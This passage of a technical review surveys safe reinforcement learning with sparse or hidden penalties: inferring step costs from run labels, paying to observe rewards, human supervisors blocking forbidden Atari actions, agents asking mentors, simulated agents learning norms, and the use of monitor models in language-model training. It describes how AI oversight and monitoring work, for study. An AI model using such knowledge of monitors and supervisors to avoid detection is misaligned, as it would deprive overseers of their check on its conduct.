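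The designer sets the share of runs that must be acceptable, normally 90%. TraCeS turns this into a limit of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 on the average total cost, which is stricter than the original requirement. If 95% of runs have an estimated probability of 1 of being acceptable and the rest have 0.1, the average probability is 0.955, which is above 0.9, but the average cost is 0.05 × (−ln 0.1) ≈ 0.115, which is over the limit.

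Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks in which robots had to keep to a speed limit or stay inside boundaries. The hidden rule allowed a total penalty of 25 per run, and each unsafe step added 1. They compared TraCeS with three methods. PPO-Lagrangian received the true penalties. The C-T baseline used a simple network to estimate each step's penalty and the limit on the total. RLSF, published in 2024 by Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, converts segment labels into labels for a classifier of individual steps, and must be given the penalty limit in advance.

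| Method | Given in advance | Tasks with average cost within 25 | Labelled runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Costs and limit | 7 of 12 | None |
| RLSF | Limit | 7 of 8 | 3,244 to 15,227 |
| C-T baseline | Neither | 5 of 12 | 6,000 or 12,000 |
| TraCeS | Neither | 12 of 12 | 2,627 to 8,832 |

RLSF's software supported only eight of the twelve tasks, and TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of those. TraCeS earned 79% to 99% as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian on eleven tasks and more on the twelfth. An average cost below 25 doesn't show that 90% of runs were acceptable. On one task the average was 24.7, so many runs may have exceeded 25.

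The label counts also understate the supervision. They exclude the recordings used to pretrain the estimator, although TraCeS stayed within the limit on four tasks without them. Each labelled run also had a label every 20 steps, or every 5 on the shorter tasks, so a 1,000-step run could supply 50 labels.

The problem was much harder with only one label at the end of each run. Using 5,000 labelled runs, TraCeS kept the average cost within the limit of 25 on two of four tasks (16.6 and 6.2) but exceeded it on the other two (26.6 and 50.8). This is a good reason for designers to judge a run at several points when they can.

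Reversing 5% of the labels on 1,000 runs raised the average cost on the Hopper task from 18 to 34, and reversing 20% raised it to 49. Average costs on the other three tasks stayed within the limit at 5% and 10%, but two slightly exceeded it at 20%. In a small test with a human judge, a simulated cheetah trained with TraCeS stayed upright in 20 of 30 runs, compared with 15 for RLSF and 10 for the baseline. The lead over RLSF is too small to rule out chance.

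### Predicting a violation and causing one

Both methods assign costs to steps that make a violation look more likely, but those steps may not have caused it. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that RCI finds statistical associations, so it identifies risky situations rather than hazardous actions. TraCeS gives a step a high cost if it occurs mainly in rejected runs and a low cost if similar steps are also common in accepted runs. With fewer labels along each run, the estimator has fewer chances to make this comparison.

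In the speed-limit tasks, for example, a run becomes unacceptable when the robot has spent too many steps over the limit. Each of those steps contributes equally, but the costs that TraCeS infers tend to peak around the step at which the total crosses the threshold. That step is the best evidence that the run has failed.

An action can also be blamed for bad luck. If a gust of wind pushes a robot towards a ledge, the predicted penalty jumps and the increase is assigned to the robot's next action, whatever it is. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show why this need not mislead the agent. If the predictions are accurate, bad luck adds the same amount on average to the penalty assigned to every action available in that state, so the actions are still ranked correctly. A large assigned penalty therefore shows little unless it is compared with the penalties for other actions in the same state.

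That comparison fails if the recordings leave out something that influenced the choice. Suppose human drivers brake hard when they see a pedestrian, but the log doesn't include pedestrians. Collisions follow 20% of hard braking and 1% of other moments, but they would have followed 60% of the pedestrian encounters if the drivers hadn't braked. When a driver brakes, the model's prediction jumps from 0.01 to 0.2, so the comparison gives braking a penalty of 0.19. An agent trained on these penalties learns not to brake, and collisions triple when pedestrians appear. If the log included pedestrians, the prediction would rise to about 0.2 as soon as one appeared. Braking would then add almost nothing, and failing to brake would add about 0.4.

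TraCeS might correct such a mistake, because it keeps collecting and labelling runs from the current policy. When the agent stops braking, more of its runs end badly, and the estimator trains on those labels. This correction requires real or simulated collisions. RCI learns from a fixed set of recordings, so the mistake would remain until someone deployed the policy and noticed it.

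## Feedback that has to be paid for

Noticing harm usually takes someone's time or money. The robot vacuum's owner, for example, has to move the sideboard to find scratches under it. In active reinforcement learning, the agent decides at every step which action to take and whether to pay to see the resulting reward. Unseen rewards and penalties still count towards the return.

Suppose cleaning under the sideboard earns 1 each time. There is a 20% chance that the robot is slightly too tall for the gap, in which case it scratches the floor on every pass, for a penalty of 10. Moving the sideboard to check costs 5. Without a check, each pass is worth 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1 on average, so the robot should leave the dust alone. If the owner checks after the first pass, the robot carries on only if the floor is unmarked. Over N passes, it can then expect

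−5 − 1 + 0.8(N − 1) = 0.8N − 6.8.

This is above zero only if N is at least 9. If the family is moving out after eight passes, the robot should never go under the sideboard, even though it would probably be safe there.

### What a look is worth

That sum was easy because one check settled the question. Now suppose the gap is equally likely to be safe or to cause a scratch, with a penalty of 20, on 20% of passes. A pass is worth +1 if the gap is safe and −3 if it isn't, for an average of −1. One clean check lowers the chance that the gap is risky from 50% to 44% and raises the average only to about −0.8. The robot would stay away whatever that check showed, so the check seems worthless on its own, but five clean checks in a row would change the robot's decision. If it has 1,000 passes ahead, it could check each of the first ten and give up at the first scratch. That plan is worth about 300,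 even after deducting for the checks.

In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020, first presented at a 2016 workshop), Krueger, Evans and colleagues point out that an agent that judges the value of each observation separately will therefore stop observing too early. An exact answer requires planning over everything the agent might come to believe. With K options that each either give a reward or don't, and n tries, the number of possible situations grows as n to the power 2K. Two options and 100 tries give about 10^8 situations, and six options and 10,000 tries give about 10^48.

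In these simple problems, the best plan is to pay to see rewards for a while and then stop for good. If seeing a reward isn't worth the price on one try, it won't be worth it on the next, when the agent knows no more and has less time to use the information. When rewards are free to see, comparing two nearly equal options loses little because either is a good choice, but when they aren't, the agent loses the price of every look. As a result, the worst-case total loss over n tries grows as n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2), which for a million tries is roughly 10,000 instead of 1,000.

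*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) explains why agents using ordinary exploration methods never give up reward to get feedback. A Q-learning agent estimates the values of "clean and look" and "clean without looking" separately. Both actions have the same effect on the floor, but looking reduces the reward by 5, so its estimate ends up 5 lower and the agent stops choosing it. An optimistic agent plans as if its most hopeful guess about the world were known to be true, and in a known world looking only loses reward. Thompson sampling fails for the same reason, because it draws one plausible version of the world at random and plans as if that version were true.

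Krueger and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb, the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates m, the number of looks in a row it would take for the second-best option to overtake the best. It keeps paying as long as

c × m < α × (expected loss from committing now),

where c is the price of a look and α is a setting. In tests with 10,000 tries and prices of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat its rivals, but its results held up better when the price changed. On a problem with six options, it did slightly better than stopping at a time fixed in advance, and it was much less sensitive to its setting.

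In tasks with several steps, the agent can save money by not looking at rewards it will receive whatever it does. Every game of chess starts from the same board, so the reward for being there can't affect any choice. Krueger and colleagues tried estimating the value of each reward's information separately. This worked well in a Y-shaped corridor where only the fork offered a choice. In a plain chain of states, agents using these estimates collected more reward than agents using a simpler rule, but paid for so many looks that they ended up with less overall. At a price of 10 per look, an agent that never looked did remarkably well in the chain. The paper doesn't present these tests as a rigorous evaluation.

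Schulze and Evans built a planner that simulates many possible futures, including some in which it observes the reward and then uses what it has learned. On 25 random problems with five states and three actions, the planner had an average return of 60.2. Observing the reward the first few times each action was taken earned 55.7, and an adapted mind-changing heuristic earned 48.5. On their most demanding task, with ten states and 50 episodes, the planner earned only 32.9, compared with 39.3 for the heuristic and 42.9 for observing the first few rewards. Observing a reward helps only if the agent uses the information well for a long time afterwards, and it does so in few of the simulated futures. Even with two options and 15 tries, the planner wrongly preferred not to observe the reward after 100,000 simulations.

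### When the agent can influence what it sees

In active reinforcement learning, the agent can always see a reward by accepting a deduction from its return. A monitored Markov decision process covers cases where the agent may have to do something else first. It adds a second process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. After each step, the monitor gives the agent either the true reward or a blank. The monitor might be a camera that covers one room, or an expert who is sometimes out.

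Optimism fails in the corridor described earlier, where the agent can see the coins' values only after pushing a button that carries a penalty. Suppose the near coin is one move away and worth 0.1, the far coin is five moves away and worth 1, and γ is 0.9. The best policy is to go straight to the far coin without pushing the button, which is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. An optimistic agent starts by assuming that each coin is worth 1, so it prefers the near coin, at 1 against 0.66. If it could see the coins' values, it would take the near coin, see 0.1 and try the far one next time. Instead it sees a blank and keeps its estimate of 1. Pushing the button would lower the total for either coin, so the agent never pushes it, even though that is the only way to learn the best policy.

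Parisi and colleagues solve this by separating exploration from reward. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state and picks the least-tried pair as a goal. If the logarithm of the time elapsed, divided by that pair's count, is above a threshold, the agent goes to the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1, each pair needs about 9 tries after 10,000 steps and 14 after a million, so exploration takes up less and less of the agent's time. The agent learns to reach its goals using a separate set of values, trained on an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It can always observe this reward.

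The 2024 experiments used small grid worlds and five kinds of monitor. One randomly hid non-zero rewards half the time. The others showed rewards only if the agent took a penalty to ask, switched on the monitor with a button, found the right expert, or completed a sequence of penalised actions. Only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of the 100 runs for every combination of grid world and monitor. Optimism was best when rewards were always visible and actions had fixed results, but hiding rewards at random was enough to make it settle on poor policies.

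This remedy is awkward for an agent that should avoid harm, because the agent has to keep trying everything. One of the grids had toxic clouds with a penalty of 10, and the rule sends the agent into them too. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover harm the agent can't undo.

### Rewards the agent can never see

Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of an agent with three ways to go. It can see that one leads to a snake and another to gold bars. The third leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, and the agent can never find out which. The paper proposes that the agent assume every hidden reward has the lowest value consistent with what it can observe. The agent therefore takes the gold, even if the third way leads to the chest.

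The agent has to distinguish a reward it can never see from one it hasn't seen yet. If it assumes the worst about both, it will not look for either. The paper's algorithm therefore alternates between episodes in which the agent seeks out rewards it hasn't yet seen and episodes in which it assumes the worst about those rewards and collects what it can. The searching episodes become rarer as training goes on. After n failed attempts to see a reward in a given place, the agent calculates an upper limit on the chance of ever seeing it there, using the same reasoning that puts an upper limit of about 3/n on a failure rate after n trials without a failure.

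The paper proves a limit on how many steps the agent can spend following a policy noticeably worse than this cautious ideal. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If a monitor works 5% of the time instead of always, the limit is 20 times as high. A result for a simpler problem suggests that no algorithm can do much better.

In the 2025 experiments, this algorithm beat the method of Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and matched it on the other five. Another test had a treasure chest, a snake and several cells with a hidden penalty of 10. The new algorithm learned to avoid those cells even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time. The older method kept visiting them because its initial guesses about them were random and never corrected. It would eventually have learned to avoid them too if those guesses had been pessimistic.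 The test also favoured pessimism, since the hidden rewards were the worst possible.

An agent that assumes the worst about rewards it can't see can forgo many of them when hidden situations resemble visible ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated robot to water plants in a room where it could see its rewards only in the left half. A strictly pessimistic agent would stay out of the right half. Their robot instead learned to predict rewards with a neural network trained on the left half, and used the predictions everywhere. It watered plants about equally well on both sides.

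Treating unseen rewards as 0 works badly. In another version of the task, the robot could see its reward at any step for a fee of 0.2. An agent that counted unseen rewards as 0 never stopped asking to see them at every step, because to that agent, watering a dry plant was worth 0.8 if it asked and nothing if it didn't. The agent that predicted its rewards soon stopped asking and found the best policy. Counting unseen penalties as 0 would also make harmful actions look harmless whenever the agent didn't see its reward.

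But predictions can also be wrong where nobody is watching. When the researchers put cacti only in the unwatched right half and penalised watering them, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants. The cacti looked different, but the robot had never observed the penalty.

To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward predictors from different random starting points. They repeatedly drew ten of these and trained the policy on the most pessimistic one, or on the average of the worst five. Such a policy is more cautious where the predictors disagree. The robot watered one type of unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often as before, and ordinary plants 16 to 30% more often. It gave most of the other unfamiliar types almost no water under any policy. In this test the left half also contained cacti, so the predictors had learned that some plants shouldn't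 be watered. If all 500 had been trained only on plants worth watering, they might have made the same wrong prediction about the cacti.

### A person who watches every move

A human supervisor can block a harmful action before it happens, so the agent does not have to cause harm in order to learn. Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2017 on three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent was about to do something forbidden, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions, and the network supervised the agent at full speed for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

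| Game | Forbidden event | Result with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | 1 per 10,000 frames, down from 50 |

Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 forbidden events in each game. The Pong supervisor worked equally well for agents with other designs. However, the team chose only events that the player can avoid at the last moment. A supervisor who must prevent an irrecoverable state needs to see the danger much earlier and know how to play.

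For comparison, the team trained agents that received a penalty for each forbidden event but that nobody blocked after the initial period. They had far fewer such events than the unsupervised agents, but the rate never seemed to reach zero in any game. To find out why, the team counted how often the supervised Pong agent still attempted the forbidden move:

| | Attempts per episode while learning | Attempts per episode with learning rate at zero |
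|---|---|---|
| Agent picks actions at random from its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always picks its most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the agent's random choices didn't help while the network was still learning. Stopping the learning cut the attempts to a quarter, and removing the random choices as well ended them. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the main cause was forgetting.

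The labour needed for supervision is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per forbidden attempt and the number of attempts the imitating network needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours. But attempts were this common only because the agent was a beginner. Supervision would take much longer once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, because it then made only one attempt in about 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days.

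Some dangers also appear only late in a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames. They suggested using agents that seek out dangers early in training, and calling the supervisor only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar place. Labelling recorded runs, as in TraCeS, does not require a supervisor to be available during the run, but the label comes too late to prevent the harm.

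### Asking a mentor when mistakes are permanent

An agent without help can't reliably avoid mistakes that can't be undone. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't know which is which, and it gets only one try. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in that situation. The agent never sees a reward or a penalty, so it learns to avoid harm without estimating how bad the harm is.

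The agent should become almost as safe as the mentor while asking on a smaller and smaller share of steps. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, any agent that asks on a share of steps shrinking to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many narrow bands, with the right action varying independently between them. There are more bands than the agent can ask about, so it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries a small risk of catastrophe, and these risks accumulate until a catastrophe is almost certain.

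The guarantee therefore needs two assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. The other, called local generalisation, is that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent in state s takes the action the mentor would take in state s′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what it would be with the mentor's action for s by at most a constant L times the distance between the two states.

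*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in a task with irreversible steps, no resets and infinitely many states. At each step, the agent predicts what the mentor would do. It then compares its current state with past states in which the mentor took that same action, counting only those where it asked because the state was unfamiliar. If the closest one is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks for help and copies the mentor. Otherwise it follows its prediction. It also asks at random now and then to improve its predictions.

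The random questions limit how often the agent predicts wrongly, and the distance rule limits the extra risk from each wrong prediction to Lε. Let T be the number of steps and n the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With the paper's settings, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, each with a risk of about T^(−2/(2n+2)). The total extra risk is the product, T^(−1/(2n+2)), which goes to zero as T grows. The number of questions and the total reward lost compared with the mentor both grow as

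T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Since this exponent is below 1, the share of steps with a question and the average loss per step both go to zero. In the 2024 paper, the number of questions grew slightly faster, as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Even with the improved exponent, the share falls very slowly unless n is small:

| Dimensions, n | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
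|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

These figures ignore constant factors, so they show only how quickly the burden grows. A robot that steers by camera must handle far more than ten dimensions, unless a compact description of its situation is enough. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

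The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state and measures distances between states perfectly, so that it always knows when a situation is unfamiliar. Detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem, and the robot that watered the cacti would have needed this ability to know when to ask. The mentor must also always answer before the agent acts. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may learn to be just as careless.

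## Learning to avoid punishment by other agents

When a driver cuts into a queue, another driver may honk as punishment, but might not notice or bother. The expected penalty is the severity of the punishment multiplied by the probability that someone delivers it. If the other drivers are still learning when to honk, that probability changes over time, so an earlier estimate of the expected penalty may no longer be accurate.

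### A late poison and a prompt punishment

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this problem in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), using populations of 12 simulated agents that all learn at once. Eight of them play in each 1,000-step episode, moving around a small two-dimensional world and eating berries. Each agent has its own neural network, sees only the coloured pixels around it, and learns by an actor-critic method with γ = 0.99.

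The berries come in 24 colours. Each is worth 4 points, and there are enough for everyone. Pink berries are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after eating one, an agent gets only 1 point per berry.

An agent can also fire a beam at a nearby agent, which costs the target 35 points and the shooter 20. The team compared three sets of rules:

- **No taboo.** Firing the beam never pays.
- **One taboo.** An agent that eats a poisonous berry changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it can't see the change itself. Hitting a marked agent removes the mark and earns the shooter 15 points overall.
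- **Two taboos.** Eating one kind of harmless berry marks an agent in the same way.

In principle, the poison alone is enough to deter the agent. If an agent eats a berry every ten steps, poisoning loses it 0.3 points per step, starting a hundred steps after it eats the poisonous berry. Discounted to the moment of eating, the loss is about 11 points, against a gain of 4. But the agent eats about ten other berries before the poison takes effect, and has to work out which one poisoned it. Without a taboo, the agents never learned to do this, and they spent as much time poisoned at the end of training as at the start.

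A punishment soon after the meal is much easier to connect with the berry, and the agents don't need to discover the poison. The sensor that penalised the robot vacuum for swallowing a ribbon worked the same way, long before the brush jammed. With either set of taboos, agents soon spent less time poisoned than they did without taboos. After the initial learning, the groups with taboos also earned more in total, although a group loses 20 points for every correct punishment and 55 for every mistaken one.

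Punishment is prompt only if another agent sees the mark, gets within range and hits the marked agent with its beam. If we ignore the poison and any delay, a punishment of 35 outweighs a gain of 4 only if it follows more than about 11% of forbidden meals. Hitting an agent with the beam has a positive expected reward only if the chance that the agent is marked is above 57%. The agents therefore have to become fairly good at punishing before they have much reason to avoid the forbidden food.

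During training, the agents first stopped firing at unmarked agents. They then hit marked agents more and more often, and after that they ate fewer forbidden berries, so punishments became rarer again.

### Why a pointless rule helped

Adding the taboo on a harmless berry wastes effort, because agents punish each other for eating it. Yet for part of training, the groups with two taboos earned more than those with one. The comparison covered 15 populations of each kind over ten equal periods of training. The groups with two taboos were ahead in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, by about 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations, going by the reported test statistics. The first two differences remained significant after correction for ten comparisons.

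Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. When two kinds of berry are forbidden instead of one, there are more marked agents to punish early in training. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so practice with the pointless rule also improves enforcement of the useful one. Obedience doesn't transfer, because an agent has to learn to avoid each colour separately, but it learns faster when the others punish reliably. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one.

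Among the populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (correlation −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could be due to chance.

The team also tested agents one at a time in a room containing only one object, for up to 30 steps and with learning switched off. Agents trained with two taboos were more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry and quicker to fire at a marked agent. These tests show what individual agents had learned, but not whether the extra practice caused it. Testing that would require giving some agents the same practice without a second taboo.

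*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the study, suggests another possible cause. Some populations with one taboo went back to firing at unmarked agents, losing 55 points each time, but no population with two taboos did. When the game was varied, the benefit of the pointless rule tended to be larger with more kinds of berry or a slower poison, though not consistently. The benefit was largest with eight players, the number in the main experiment. A pointless rule may therefore help little in a game where the harm is easier to discover.

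In related work on people, *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) examines whether those who watch others punish certain violations learn general rules of enforcement that they apply to new violations. As the title indicates, people adjust how they punish after watching others.

The simulated agents punished each other only because the researchers rewarded them with 15 points for doing so. The researchers also decided which berries were taboo. The experiment shows how agents can learn to enforce and obey a rule, but does not explain where the rule comes from or why anyone would enforce it.

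### Learning from everyone's punishments

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the rules emerge from the agents' own behaviour. An action in the games counts as a transgression only if the group tends to punish it. When an agent could punish somebody, its classifier, a network that takes the scene as input, predicts whether the group would. The agent gets a bonus for punishing when the classifier predicts that the group would, and a deduction, usually twice as large, for punishing otherwise.

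The classifier learns from a public record of every agent's opportunities to punish and what each agent did with them. This makes examples of punishment much less sparse. If 16 agents are each punished once per 1,000 steps, the public record gains 16 examples in that time, compared with the one an agent would get from its own experience.

The training method can also turn a slight tendency to punish one behaviour more than another into a rule, because it gives punished and unpunished cases equal total weight, however rare punishments are. Suppose the group has equal numbers of opportunities to punish idle and working agents, and punishes 3% of the idle and 1% of the working. Three-quarters of all punishments then fall on idle agents, who make up only about half of the unpunished cases. The classifier's output for an idle agent would be about 0.6, above its threshold of 0.5, so every agent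 would start to earn a bonus for punishing idleness.

The public record directly helps agents only in deciding whom to punish. An agent still learns to obey from the punishments it receives, and the record helps with this indirectly because it leads other agents to punish more consistently.

In the first game, 16 agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Berries grow faster when one colour dominates, but replanting takes time that an agent could spend eating. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half preferred green. With the classifier, groups grew more of a single colour and earned more in total. In the second game, agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, and groups with the classifier again did better. They used the beam at least as often as groups without it, so the improvement must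 have come from using it differently.

Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who don't work, the classifiers learn to approve of planting blue. The record is also an imperfect measure of what the group disapproves of, because an agent that doesn't punish counts as approving, even if it was busy eating, and agents sometimes fire at each other just to reach a berry first.

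Vinitsky and colleagues also tried training each classifier only on punishments that its own agent had witnessed. In ten runs of the pollution game, groups of these agents earned more than groups without a classifier but less than groups with the full record.

In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training the classifiers after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When the classifiers kept learning, the group's reward rose early and then fell. One possible reason is the forgetting described earlier, which can begin once agents stop misbehaving. Another is that some agents kept punishing cooperative behaviour while exploring, and the classifier learned to recommend this. The experiment didn't distinguish between these explanations.

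### Inferring the rule from obedience

When a rule works, there may be hardly any punishments to learn from, but an agent can still learn the rule by watching others obey it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that learn this way. For example, if everyone walks past the ripe apples on a neighbour's land, an agent can infer that there is probably a rule against taking them.

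Each agent starts with a list of possible rules and a probability for each. After watching what the others do, it updates these with Bayes' rule:

P(rule | actions) ∝ P(actions | rule) × P(rule).

The agent works out how likely an action would be under a rule by calculating action values for someone who obeys that rule, then assuming that others choose their actions as in Boltzmann exploration.

An agent can learn a rule from very few observations. Every rule starts at a probability of 5%, and the agent adopts it at 95%, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by 361. Suppose a passer-by leaves an apple alone 80% of the time if there is a rule and 20% of the time if there isn't. Each untouched apple then multiplies the odds by 4, so five are enough.

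In the main test, a learner watched three experienced agents that followed five rules about apples, pollution and payment. It became confident of most of the rules within 300 steps, but was only about 40% confident of the rule that farmers must pay cleaners, probably because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan describe this as orders of magnitude less experience than model-free learning from punishments requires. They compare their 300 steps with the "millions" of steps in earlier work on other games. They did not train a model-free agent on their own game, so the comparison mixes differences between the methods with differences between the tasks.

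The two kinds of agent also start with very different knowledge. An agent in the berry experiments has to learn from pixels how to move, eat and aim. The Bayesian learner can see everything that happens and starts with:

- a list of 68 possible rules, which includes all five real ones
- a reasonably accurate model of how the world and the other agents behave
- the assumption that the others know the rules and follow them
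- a built-in cost of 1 for breaking a prohibition, as much as it gains from eating an apple.

The result shows that an agent with this knowledge can identify a rule quickly. A comparison with a model-free agent that had the same model of the world and a similar motive to obey would make it clearer how much of this speed comes from Bayesian inference.

The learner also adopted many rules that didn't exist. With five real rules, it found 83% of them, but only 32% of the rules it adopted were real. With one real rule, only 6% of the rules it adopted were real. These averages imply roughly nine to twelve wrong rules out of 68, however many real ones there were. Some wrong rules overlapped with real ones, such as a duty to clean the river at 40% pollution when the real threshold was 30%. Others came from coincidences. For example, the other agents kept cleaning the river, so it never became very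 dirty, and the learner adopted a rule against moving when the river was very dirty.

Learning rules by watching others obey them fails when obedience is hard to see. In another experiment, agents "died" after a fixed time and newcomers who knew no rules replaced them. A ban on taking too many apples persisted even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties that applied to one role, such as cleaning the river, disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. Newcomers had few agents in the same role to watch, and those agents often abandoned a duty halfway through because they reconsidered every ten steps which rules to follow.

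### Explicit rules and where they come from

An explicit rule has practical advantages over a reaction stored in a network. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that if rules have a language-like structure, agents can combine them, apply them to new situations, tell each other about them and debate them. An agent's owner can also read the list of rules and delete a mistaken one. If a network has learned to avoid pink berries, its owner can't easily tell whether it is avoiding the colour, the poison or the punishment.

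The main objection is that the agent can only learn rules already on its list. If the real rule is "don't pick apples after dark" and no rule on the list involves darkness, the agent will miss the rule or settle on a wrong one that fits the same behaviour. A longer list makes this less likely but increases the chance that a wrong rule fits by coincidence. It also makes exact inference harder, since 68 rules can form about 3 × 10^20 different sets. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan avoid comparing whole sets by judging each rule separately, which is one reason their learner adopts overlapping rules. They suggest that a language model could supply the candidate rules. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier needs no list, but it can only learn rules about things visible in a single image.

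Recent systems learn rules or accept them from people. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) infers readable rules and lowers a deep Q-learning agent's reward when it breaks them. The system can later add exceptions to a rule it has learned. The system therefore does not need a fixed list of rules, but a designer still has to choose the terms in which it can express them.

Other researchers write the norms themselves. In a method called normative restraining bolts, the agent receives a penalty whenever it violates a norm. According to AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025), designers have to find the penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent when a norm changes. Even the best policy may not minimise violations. The paper it summarises, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025),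 tries to solve these problems by treating each norm as a separate objective. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) tested explicit norms in the arcade game Pac-Man, including conflicting norms and duties with a time limit, and report better overall performance.

In these systems, the training program detects and penalises every violation. They are evidence that agents can follow explicit rules, but they don't test whether such rules help when some violations go unpunished.

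### Expected punishment and other reasons to comply

Fear of punishment is only one explanation of why people follow norms. In *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, Morris and Cushman (2018) translate the main theories into reinforcement learning terms and ask which part of a decision a norm changes. Someone waiting at a red light on an empty road may expect a fine, which changes the predicted consequences of crossing. They may dislike breaking rules, which changes the reward. Or they may wait out of habit, because past experience has given crossing a low value and they don't work out what would happen this time.

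Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, bases an account of moral judgement on the difference between habit and prediction, which corresponds to the difference between model-free and model-based learning. Colombo (2013), in *Two Neurocomputational Building Blocks of Social Norm Compliance*, proposes that the brain combines Bayesian inference and reinforcement learning to produce compliance with norms. Other theories, as Westra and Andrews note in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, appeal instead to shared intentions or specially evolved mental mechanisms.

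The three simulations build in different motives:

| Agents | Why they punish | Why they obey |
|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | 15 points from the environment | To avoid losing 35 points |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | A bonus for agreeing with the group | To avoid the beam, which freezes them and can cost 10 points |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | They don't | A built-in cost for breaking a rule |

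The difference matters if enforcement stops. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how much someone complies for the norm's own sake by how little their compliance depends on external rewards. By this measure, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents are the most committed, since they comply without being punished, but only because their designers built them to.

The agents in the taboo experiment are harder to classify. They avoided forbidden berries even in the empty test room, where nobody could punish them. This looks like habit, but during training a mark stayed on an agent until somebody hit it, so avoiding the berry made sense even with no one in sight. To tell which it was, an experimenter could switch off the punishments, let the agents go on learning, and see how long they kept avoiding the harmless berry.

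## Penalties in the training of language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt and the text so far are the state, and the next token is the action. Suppose a customer-service chatbot writes an 800-token reply that insults the customer halfway through, and the training program scores the finished reply −1. That score is the only feedback on all 800 actions, and it doesn't identify the insult as the reason for the penalty. If insults are also rare, feedback is sparse in two ways, because each reply gets only one score and few replies are penalised for insults.

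### Where the penalty comes from

In the oldest arrangement, the score comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of pairs of responses to score the preferred one higher. Rude replies therefore score badly even without a rule against rudeness. Some trainers add a cost model, a second network that scores only harm. For code and mathematics, an automatic check such as a set of tests can replace both. A monitor, usually another language model, can look for behaviour that is hard to test for. It may read the trained model's answer, its actions, or the reasoning it wrote before answering.

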